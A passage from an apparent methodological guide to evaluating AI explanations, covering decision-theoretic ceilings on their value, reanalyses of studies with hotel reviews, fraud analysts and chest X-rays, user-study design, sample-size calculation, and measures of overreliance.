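If the diagnoses were coin tosses, small groups would still score well on the half used for counting. They would score only about 50% on the other half, so step 4 would discard them. Step 2 ensures that a case's input group determines its output and explanation group. Without that step, the estimates could rank an explanation above the input it came from.

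The result can be too high, because keeping the best of many groupings favours lucky ones, especially as the published procedure chooses by the score on both halves together. A third set of cases, kept aside until the end, would expose this. The result can also be too low, because grouping discards detail that a person can see, so participants might score above the supposed ceiling. Guo and colleagues say that a trial should therefore show people the grouped inputs. That is hard to do with X-rays, and diagnosing from a blend of twenty scans would be a different task from a radiologist's normal work.

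They demonstrate the method on hospital records with chest X-rays, using the biopsy payoffs with ε = 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of R(∅). Similar and counterfactual examples had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all four fell far short of 0.12. To stand in for doctors' decisions, the team applied a rule to findings in radiology reports, and they took blood tests for heart trouble as the truth. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that these decisions contained almost none of the useful information, but that figure mostly describes the rule rather than doctors' judgment.

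In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the groups with a trained predictor. One version predicts the state from people's decisions alone, and another from the decisions plus the new signal. For each case, they choose the best action under each prediction. The signal's complementary value is the average difference in score. They warn that the predictor needs cross-validation (tests on cases left out of its training) and that its probabilities must be accurate, because the method treats them as an ideal user's beliefs.

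People may also know things that aren't in the recorded inputs, such as how the patient looked. An evaluator can check for this by comparing R(X) with R(X ∪ D), the score of an ideal user who has both the inputs and people's decisions. If R(X ∪ D) is higher, the decisions contain outside knowledge, and R(X ∪ D) is the proper ceiling.

### Why an ideal user gains nothing from the explanation

Suppose that software produces the explanation from the input x and the output ŷ, so that z = E(x, ŷ) for some fixed procedure E. An ideal user who has x and ŷ could run E herself. She already knows what z will be, so seeing it rules out no possibility:

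p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

With the same beliefs she picks the same action and gets the same score, so R(X ∪ Ŷ ∪ Z) = R(X ∪ Ŷ). Random steps in the procedure, such as LIME's choice of which words to hide, don't change this, because random numbers carry no information about the patient. By the same argument, if she has everything the model used, she doesn't need the model's output either. The ideal user already knows how often each state occurs with each input, which a classifier only estimates.

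An explanation can therefore help people only by making up for their limits. Most people learn something when told that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, even though the number itself determines them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute, and under this definition computation can create information. A heatmap can likewise help a radiologist by drawing her attention to a faint shadow she would have missed.

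Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of user who could benefit from an explanation. Some perceive the input poorly, and the explanation makes the relevant evidence easier to see. Others have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and the explanation helps them judge when to defer to the model. A user who knows nothing about how inputs or outputs relate to the truth can't benefit in either way and needs a direct statement instead, such as "this diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right".

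Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations improve decisions only when combined with people's intuitions about the task. They give the example of an alien who sorts articles by topic but understands no human language. Highlighting "basketball" can teach the alien that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. It can't help the alien judge whether the model is right about a given article, but it could help a human reader, who knows what basketball is.

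Those intuitions can mislead. In a set of genuine and fake hotel reviews, a classifier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was a real clue, because people who invent a stay tend to leave out more specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who didn't know this might dismiss it as an obvious mistake.

### Two studies of reviews, reanalysed

The fake hotel reviews come from Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Paid online workers judged whether reviews were genuine, with 80 participants in each condition and 20 reviews per participant. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 61.9% when they saw the label assigned by a classifier that was right 87% of the time. Other groups saw the label with an explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated how much each explanation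 added to people's accuracy beyond the label:

| Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the ten words with most weight | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of ten random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to the room for improvement, because people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. But the random heatmap, which contained no information about the classifier's reasoning, had about two-thirds of the real heatmap's effect, and the intervals for the two effects overlap. This suggests that much of the gain came from something other than learning how the classifier reasoned.

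Like the radiologists who score 0.74 when they could get 0.80 by accepting everything, the participants would have done better by always following the classifier, which was right about 87% of the time. With the real heatmap, they followed it 78.7% of the time and scored 72.5%. If they had followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, they would have scored 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71%, so they showed little ability to tell good labels from bad ones. Another group saw no explanation but read that the classifier was about 87% accurate, and they scored 74.6%.

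The second reanalysis covers an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Here the comparison group saw the model's label and its confidence.

| Highlighted words | Books: value (95% interval) | Beer: value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the model's preferred label | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
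| Evidence for both labels | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| One or the other, depending on the case | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Words chosen by an expert | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

For book reviews, the evidence for the preferred label had an independent value of about half the theoretic value, so it carried information about the right answer. But people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it. Most of the explanations added almost nothing for an ideal user who already had people's decisions.

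Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this failure. The result does fit the framework, but the prediction doesn't follow strictly from the definitions, because an explanation with no independent value can still help someone notice what is in the input, which is how explanations are supposed to help. They accept that a ranking by independent value may not match usefulness in practice. The case for using these values to forecast whether an explanation will help is still weak, since it rests on two studies, both analysed after the results were known. The values are better for identifying tasks on which nobody could have improved much.

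### When the unknown is a fact about the model

The proof that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation assumes a fixed procedure E. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a patient is ill, because the model is the same in every case. It is less reasonable for an auditor, who doesn't know which model she has.

Suppose there are two equally likely networks, one that relies on the hospital's printed label and one that relies on the lungs. Both output "pneumonia" for a scan that has the referral hospital's label and obvious signs of disease, so after seeing the scan and output, the auditor still gives each network a 50% chance. A heatmap that accurately shows what the network relies on would tell the auditor which one it is, because it would be bright on the label for one and on the lungs for the other. The explanation is now z = E(x, ŷ, m), where m stands for the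 model's internals. The proof no longer applies because the auditor can't work out z from x and ŷ alone. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that when people have no intuitions about the task, an explanation can still improve their knowledge of the model, though not of the right answer.

She could also learn about the network by testing it on more scans. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) compares this kind of testing with learning from explanations. For a linear model, f(x) = w · x, the gradient (how fast the output changes with each part of the input) is w itself, so one gradient reveals the entire model. For a certain kind of two-layer network, gradients reduce the number of queries needed by a factor of roughly the input's size. An explanation can therefore save queries when she wants to know how the network behaves, though unlimited testing would eventually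 give the same answer. Even unlimited testing may not be enough to show how someone trained the network, because two networks with different training histories can produce identical outputs.

An explanation that depends on the model's internals may still be uninformative. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They prove that for flexible models like neural networks, SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing. Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as the average training case or a black image, and their scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two. The scores therefore depend on what the model does far from the user's scan, and two networks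 can have the same scores but react differently when someone covers the watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model many times instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem requires a method to work for every model in a very broad class. An auditor who has narrowed the possibilities to two known networks may do much better, and Guo and colleagues' values would reflect that because they are averages over a prior. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across models in experiments on eight standard datasets.

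How much an explanation can help also depends on how the decision is scored. *Explaining Models* (Yang, Yoder and Zentefis, 2025) studies a decision-maker who must choose one policy for a model too complex to understand, such as a regulator deciding where self-driving cars may operate. The explanation is a simpler model, fitted by least squares. If the regulator cares about the average outcome and the payoffs have a suitable form, this explanation is as good as full knowledge of the model, because the fit preserves the average output. If the regulator cares about the worst case, an explanation of this kind is no better than none, because a few coefficients can't determine what the model does in every situation.

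In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman says that the ceiling on how much an explanation could help depends on the task, not on the explanation method. Her example is an audit for toxic training data, the third demonstration in Guo and colleagues' paper. That audit also shows why her claim needs a limit. The team randomly assigned each test comment to one of two transformers, only one of which had trained on toxic comments. The auditor sees the comment, the transformer's reply, and descriptions of one to five sparse-autoencoder features.

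Because the assignment was random, the comment alone carries no information about the answer, so R(X) equals R(∅) and the theoretic value is zero by the original definition. The published estimates were higher, presumably because the grouping procedure builds information about the output and the features into the input groups. This gives a usable ceiling, but it depends on which explanations the evaluator includes, and a method that revealed more of the transformer's internals could raise it.

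The estimated independent value rose until the explanation included three features, then levelled off about 4% below the ceiling. In the behavioural test, the team prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to act as the auditor, and no people took part.

| Features shown | Gain in the simulated auditor's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
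| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the simulated auditor failed to extract much of the information the features offered. Only the prompt with features told Qwen to act as a security analyst, which complicates the comparison. That wording can't explain the whole pattern, since it was also there when one feature made no difference. A larger problem is that the audit included only two transformers. The intervals are narrow because the audit tested many comments, and they don't show whether the same features would expose toxic training in a third transformer.

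## Designing the user study

Only a trial can show that an explanation helps people, though estimates made in advance can show that a trial isn't worth running. A trial's result depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how often the model is wrong and what the comparison group sees. These choices come up whether participants verify diagnoses, look for a bias or predict outputs, but the best choice sometimes depends on the goal.

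### What to compare the explanation with

Every study needs a no-explanation baseline to measure B₀, the average score without explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a study that lacked one. Five anaesthetists used records of past operations to predict when a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than on their own. None of them saw the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

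Adding a group that works without AI shows how much of the benefit comes from the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked online workers to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate. Participants were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The explanations accounted for 6 points of the 28-percentage-point improvement. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants with explanations did no better than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

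People may do better with an explanation than without one even if its content doesn't help them. They may look harder at a case because there is more on the screen, as the random heatmap in Lai and Tan's hotel-review study suggests. To test for this, a study can include a control explanation that gives no real reason for the AI's output. One experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a map of what stands out to the eye in an image, computed without using the classifier. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts explanations that listed random features of a transaction, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in its timestamp. If the explanations are in words, the control can be a statement that is true but uninformative. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had an AI assistant recommend chess moves. One group read informative explanations,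 such as that the move attacks the king and rook at once, while another read only that the move was the best one.

A control explanation should look as plausible as the real one. The fraud analysts rated their information as worse with random or irrelevant explanations than with none, although they had the same data and score. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong. A real explanation taken from another case would be harder to recognize as wrong, though it could also mislead people.

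Apart from the explanations, the screen should be the same for everyone. In the chess study, each explanation briefly blurred everything else, so people without explanations could move sooner. Because the score depended partly on speed, this delay may have hidden some of the benefit of the informative explanations.

### The same people or different people

If each person works in only one condition, what they learn there can't affect their results in another. This matters most in studies of finding biases and understanding models. An auditor who has found the hospital label with the help of heatmaps will still know about it when she works without them. To test her in both conditions, the evaluator would need a second network with a different bias.

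In a verification study, each case is new, so the same radiologists can diagnose some scans with heatmaps and others without. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer radiologists. The order of the conditions has to vary, because people get better with practice and worse with fatigue.

When few participants are available, an evaluator may have to show every condition to each of them. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so they assigned transactions to conditions at random and had every analyst work through all the conditions in sequence. Among the explanations, SHAP came first and the random and irrelevant ones came last. Analysts were slower with SHAP than with random features, but the team notes that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

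### How often the model is wrong

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong about 6 of the 24 plates. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. How well people did with each depended on whether the AI was right:

| Explanation | Correct answers when the AI was right | Correct answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
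| Similar plates | 78% | 63% |
| List of ingredients | 81% | 48% |

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these figures give overall accuracies of 74% for similar plates and 73% for ingredients. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, similar plates would give 77% and ingredients 79%. Ingredients overtake similar plates when the AI's accuracy passes 83%. The three-point advantage of ingredients could be due to chance, but the example shows how an unrealistic error rate can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong explanation.

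Evaluators often include extra errors because the model's real error rate may produce too few to measure overreliance well. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, someone who sees 20 cases will meet one error on average. With more errors, the evaluator can measure people's accuracy separately on right and wrong outputs, then weight the two figures by the model's real error rate to estimate overall accuracy. However, people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, and the weighting does not correct for this. To check for this effect, the evaluator can have a smaller group work at the real error rate.

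### Whether explanations stay visible

Radiologists who will have heatmaps at work should also have them in the test. Deciding whether to show explanations during the test is harder when participants must predict the model's output, because an explanation can give away the answer. If a language model answers questions by picking out a phrase in a passage, a map of the words that mattered may highlight that phrase, and participants can copy it without learning how the model works.

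Many studies therefore show explanations during practice and hide them during the test. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that this makes the test unlike the practice, and that people may need more examples than a study can show them. They kept the explanations visible and highlighted ten words with each method, so that neither method could reveal more by highlighting more words. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but some of the gain over the no-explanation baseline could still come from copying.

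The intended use can determine whether participants should see explanations during the test. If the hospital's staff will see an explanation with every scan, the test should include explanations. If staff will study the network only once, before installation, the test should measure what they remember.

Explanations can also contain facts that the comparison group lacks. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of energy forecasts, with language models as the readers. The explanations drew on SHAP values and on statistics about the forecasting model's past errors. To measure what the prose added, the team gave both groups of readers the values and statistics but gave only one group the text.

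### What participants already believe

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits what one already believes. It can distort prediction tests, as when a doctor scores well by reading the scans and ignoring the network.

González and colleagues tested for this with two language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One usually answered as a person would. The other followed the odd rule of picking the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. Participants predicted the model's answers with either no explanation or one of two kinds of highlighting, and saw the real answer after each prediction. The table shows how often they predicted correctly.

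| Explanation | Model that answers like a person | Model with the odd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

An evaluator who tested only the first model would have preferred Integrated Gradients, but plain gradients did better on the second. Without explanations, participants never worked out the odd rule. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer.

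Another group looked at explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better in general. When the choice was between the good model and the one with the odd rule, they were right 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When it was between the good model and a mediocre one, they were right 52% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 85% with plain gradients.

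An evaluator can reduce the effect of participants' prior beliefs by including models that behave strangely or cases that people get right but the model gets wrong, or by inventing a subject, such as prescribing medicine to aliens. These methods don't suit a verification study, where a radiologist, for example, uses her beliefs about lungs to do the task. The evaluator should instead recruit people who know what the intended users know.

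### Training, pay and time

Participants need enough practice to learn what an explanation means. In González and colleagues' study, accuracy improved after about 15 examples when participants saw either kind of highlighting, but not when they saw no explanations. The team left each participant's first 15 answers out of the main analysis. A study with only ten examples might have missed much of the benefit.

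Online studies usually include attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recruited 320 people and kept 316 after these checks. Excluding data because of how people perform on the task is riskier. Shymanski and colleagues removed chess puzzles that participants left unfinished, took over five minutes to solve or got wrong more than ten times, which reduced the test data from 371 attempts to 208. If an explanation affects who gives up, the remaining attempts no longer give a fair comparison.

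Payment affects how hard people try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that few studies of human decisions with AI discuss this. A flat fee encourages people to finish quickly, but a bonus can also discourage care. In the pilot of the chess study, people earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without a mistake, so after one mistake they had no reason to be careful. The team changed the rule so that each mistake took away a fifth of the puzzle's bonus. Ideally, the bonus follows the payoff table, because otherwise participants are solving a different problem from the one the evaluator scores.

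Time limits make sense when the real job has them. González and colleagues point to psychological research in which time pressure made people rely more on prior beliefs, so an artificial limit may make explanations look less useful. In most studies it is better to record time as an outcome than to limit it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that time is easy to measure but very noisy.

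Asking people to think aloud may change what they do. In Buçinca and colleagues' main experiment, most people preferred the lists of ingredients. When 11 others did the same task while describing their thoughts, 8 preferred the similar plates. The team suspects that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. A sample of 11 is too small to establish this, but the possibility is a reason to run think-aloud sessions separately from the main trial.

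### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two studies at one online retailer show how much these choices can matter. The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score. Software approves most low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, and analysts review the uncertain cases in between. The same three analysts took part in both studies.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts accept or decline real past orders in three stages. The analysts saw 200 orders with the transaction data alone, 200 with the data and the score, and 300 with explanations from each of three methods. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees, each listed the six features that counted most towards the score. Half of the orders were fraudulent. The main measures were accuracy and time.

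Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several members of the first team, then made the study more like the job:

- They used the real fraud rate among reviewed orders, about 15%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The random and irrelevant explanations served as controls.
- Each condition had 500 orders.
- The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

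This last measure is a payoff table in dollars. The team estimated that approving a legitimate order brings in four times its value, because the customer will return. Declining such an order loses 0.8 times its value on average, since some customers pay another way and most come back. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts. With these figures, an analyst should decline an order when the chance of fraud is above 0.8 / 3.8, or 21%.

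| Analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Seconds, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
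| … with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| … with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate but did not appreciably change revenue. Adding explanations improved none of these measures. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and analysts lost about as much revenue with real explanations as with random or irrelevant ones.

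Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from that of the first study, which they say found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But in that study, Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The central question is whether explanations improve decisions once analysts have the score, and neither study found a clear benefit. The results reverse more clearly on how the score affects accuracy.

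A different fraud rate alone could have changed the first study's ranking. With data only, analysts caught 35.9% of frauds and wrongly declined 15.7% of legitimate orders, compared with 31.1% and 12.0% with SHAP. When half the orders are fraudulent, data only is more accurate, at 62.0% versus 59.7%. If 15% were fraudulent, the same rates would give an accuracy of 77.0% for data only and 79.5% for SHAP.

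Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real fraud rate. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, that policy would lose about 13% of possible revenue, which is worse than any result in the table.

The times in the second study include an assumed ten minutes for each order that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9% of orders when they had only the data and 2.2% when they also had the score. That difference accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. The assumed time accounts for only about 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP explanations added.

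With only three analysts, neither study shows how others would respond. The second included everyone who did this job for the retailer, so its results are more useful for the retailer's own question than for a general one.

### Why ratings cannot replace performance

The fraud analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions when they had only the data and 24% when they also had the score. Explanations raised the share by more than another ten percentage points. Their decisions did not improve accordingly, so a survey alone would have made the explanations look successful.

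Ratings can also depend on the task. Before the main experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked other participants to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the plate. In that task, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. When people had to judge the plates, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients and 65% trusted them more, although people caught fewer of the AI's errors with those lists. The team suggests that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, while those judging plates could ignore them.

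In the chess study, people were about equally satisfied whether they received informative explanations, empty ones or none, so satisfaction did not measure the quality of the explanations. On a test without explanations, people who had practised with informative ones scored significantly higher than those who had practised with empty ones, but not significantly higher than those who had practised with none.

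In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the same team (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) repeated the comparison with a simpler task. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. In the test, each year of error took away a quarter of the bonus for that choice. People who had practised with informative explanations earned more than both other groups, but they were no more satisfied than those who had read empty ones. Researchers wrote the explanations in both studies, and the tests measured how well people had learned chess or pension rules. The results are therefore better evidence about ratings than about explanations of AI models.

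In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how well people judge their own understanding of an AI. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw moments from the game with explanations of an agent's behaviour and had to say which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would give 25%. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

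| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct answers when confident or very confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers when they used it were barely better than guesses. They were confident or very confident about 55% of those answers. They gave the lowest rating to the description of expected rewards, which produced the second-best accuracy. Much of that accuracy came from the easy clue that only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show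 how much people could have worked out from the game alone.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings measure opinions, which can vary with the wording of a question and with who answers it. Ratings are still useful because people may not use a tool they dislike. Interviews can also suggest improvements. The fraud analysts, for example, wanted to see how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. Asking people how confident they are in each answer shows whether an explanation makes them overconfident.

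Explanations that people find helpful can even make their decisions worse. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a study that used a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but this group chose worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents did improve decisions, although it explained nothing about the model.

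### How many people a study needs

The size of a study depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. Suppose people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. This chance is the study's power. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

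Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the evaluator must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises n to about 3,600 judgements per condition, or 180 people. A study with an explanation, a control explanation and a no-explanation baseline would need 540 people.

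| Judgements per person | People per condition, correlation 0.1 | People per condition, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 238 | 350 |
| 20 | 181 | 300 |
| 40 | 153 | 275 |
| 100 | 136 | 260 |

Asking each person for more judgements soon stops helping. If judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs at least 125 people per condition, however many cases each person sees.

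Testing the same people in both conditions reduces the required sample size far more. If each person judges 10 cases with explanations and 10 without, the study needs about 112 people in total, compared with 360 in two separate groups. This estimate assumes that the explanation helps everyone about equally and that nothing carries over from one condition to the other.

All these figures are for studies in which participants see different cases. If everyone judges the same 20 scans, the result may depend on those scans, and adding people won't fix that. The evaluator should draw each person's cases from a large pool and use an analysis that allows for differences between cases as well as between people.

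Many researchers choose their sample size to detect a conventional "medium" effect instead of an improvement that matters for the task. *Explanation Navigator* arrived at 53 people per condition this way, and *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) arrived at 244 people across four conditions. Between two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation. In the example above, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a medium effect is a gain of about 8.5 points. With 53 people per condition, a study would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gain of 5 points.

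*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports its calculation more usefully, because readers can see which effects the study might miss. It estimates how much accuracy would vary between people and calculates that 50 participants per condition would give 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points in a predicted direction.

Studies with experts are often much smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer users, and only six of those acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

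A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a useful one. With 500 orders per condition, Amarasinghe and colleagues could reliably detect only changes in accuracy of about 7 points or more, even if every decision was independent. To claim that an explanation makes no practical difference, an evaluator should decide beforehand which effects are too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out larger ones. Lukassen and colleagues did this for their written explanations. In their first experiment, the language models judged how large each forecast's error was. After 720 judgements, there was only a 35% probability that the full set of information made no practical difference compared with the forecast and its inputs alone. The team had required 95%, so they could not rule out a useful effect.

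## Scoring whether people can verify a decision

In the second fraud study, the analysts would have been right more often if they had approved every order. Verifying diagnoses raises the same problem. If a network is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who accepts everything scores 90% without catching any errors. A colleague who catches half of the errors but also rejects one in ten correct diagnoses scores 86%. Overall accuracy is still the usual measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 16 of them reported the accuracy of final decisions.

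### Overreliance, underreliance and complementary performance

A more informative score separates the cases where the network is right from those where it is wrong. In this invented example, a network answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for 1,000 scans, and radiologists who see heatmaps accept or reject each answer.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepts | 870 | 40 |
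| Radiologist rejects | 30 | 60 |

Overreliance is the share of the network's wrong answers that the radiologists accept, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject, here 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. Someone who accepts everything has 100% overreliance and no underreliance. Dividing the 40 by all 1,000 scans would give 4%, which looks harmless only because the network is seldom wrong. Both rates measure what people do rather than how they feel about the AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish overreliance from trust in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, since people may also rely on a system to save time.

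Each scan has only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Together, the radiologists and the network are therefore right on 930 scans, or 93%. If radiologists working alone score 85%, the team beats both them and the network. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this complementary performance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and note that earlier studies had rarely achieved it. In one study of income prediction, people scored 65% alone and 73% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 75%.

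A study of complementary performance still needs a no-explanation baseline. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) identifies three experiments in which human-AI teams with explanations outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, but so did teams that saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence.

Team accuracy depends on people's skill at the task as well as their ability to verify the AI's answers. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and when it is wrong they work out the answer themselves. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so Avery's team scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, even though they verify equally well. When people who reject the AI's answer must then find their own,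 an evaluator should score their verdict on the AI's answer separately from their final answer.

### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

An explanation can reduce underreliance by making people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance on AI advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain came from cases where the advice was right.

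Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, d′, from their general readiness to accept, c. If H is the share of right outputs they accept and F the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. A negative c means that people lean towards accepting. For the radiologists in the table, H is 0.967 and F is 0.40, so d′ is about 2.1 and c about −0.8. Suppose a new heatmap leads them to accept 99% of right answers and 59% of wrong ones. Team accuracy stays at 93% and d′ at 2.1, but overreliance has risen from 40% to 59%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a shift of this kind: systems that recommended an answer lowered the amount of evidence people required, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

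Accepting an answer also isn't always reliance, since the radiologist may have reached the same diagnosis herself. Many studies therefore ask people to answer alone, show them the AI's advice and let them revise. This allows two further measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
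- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

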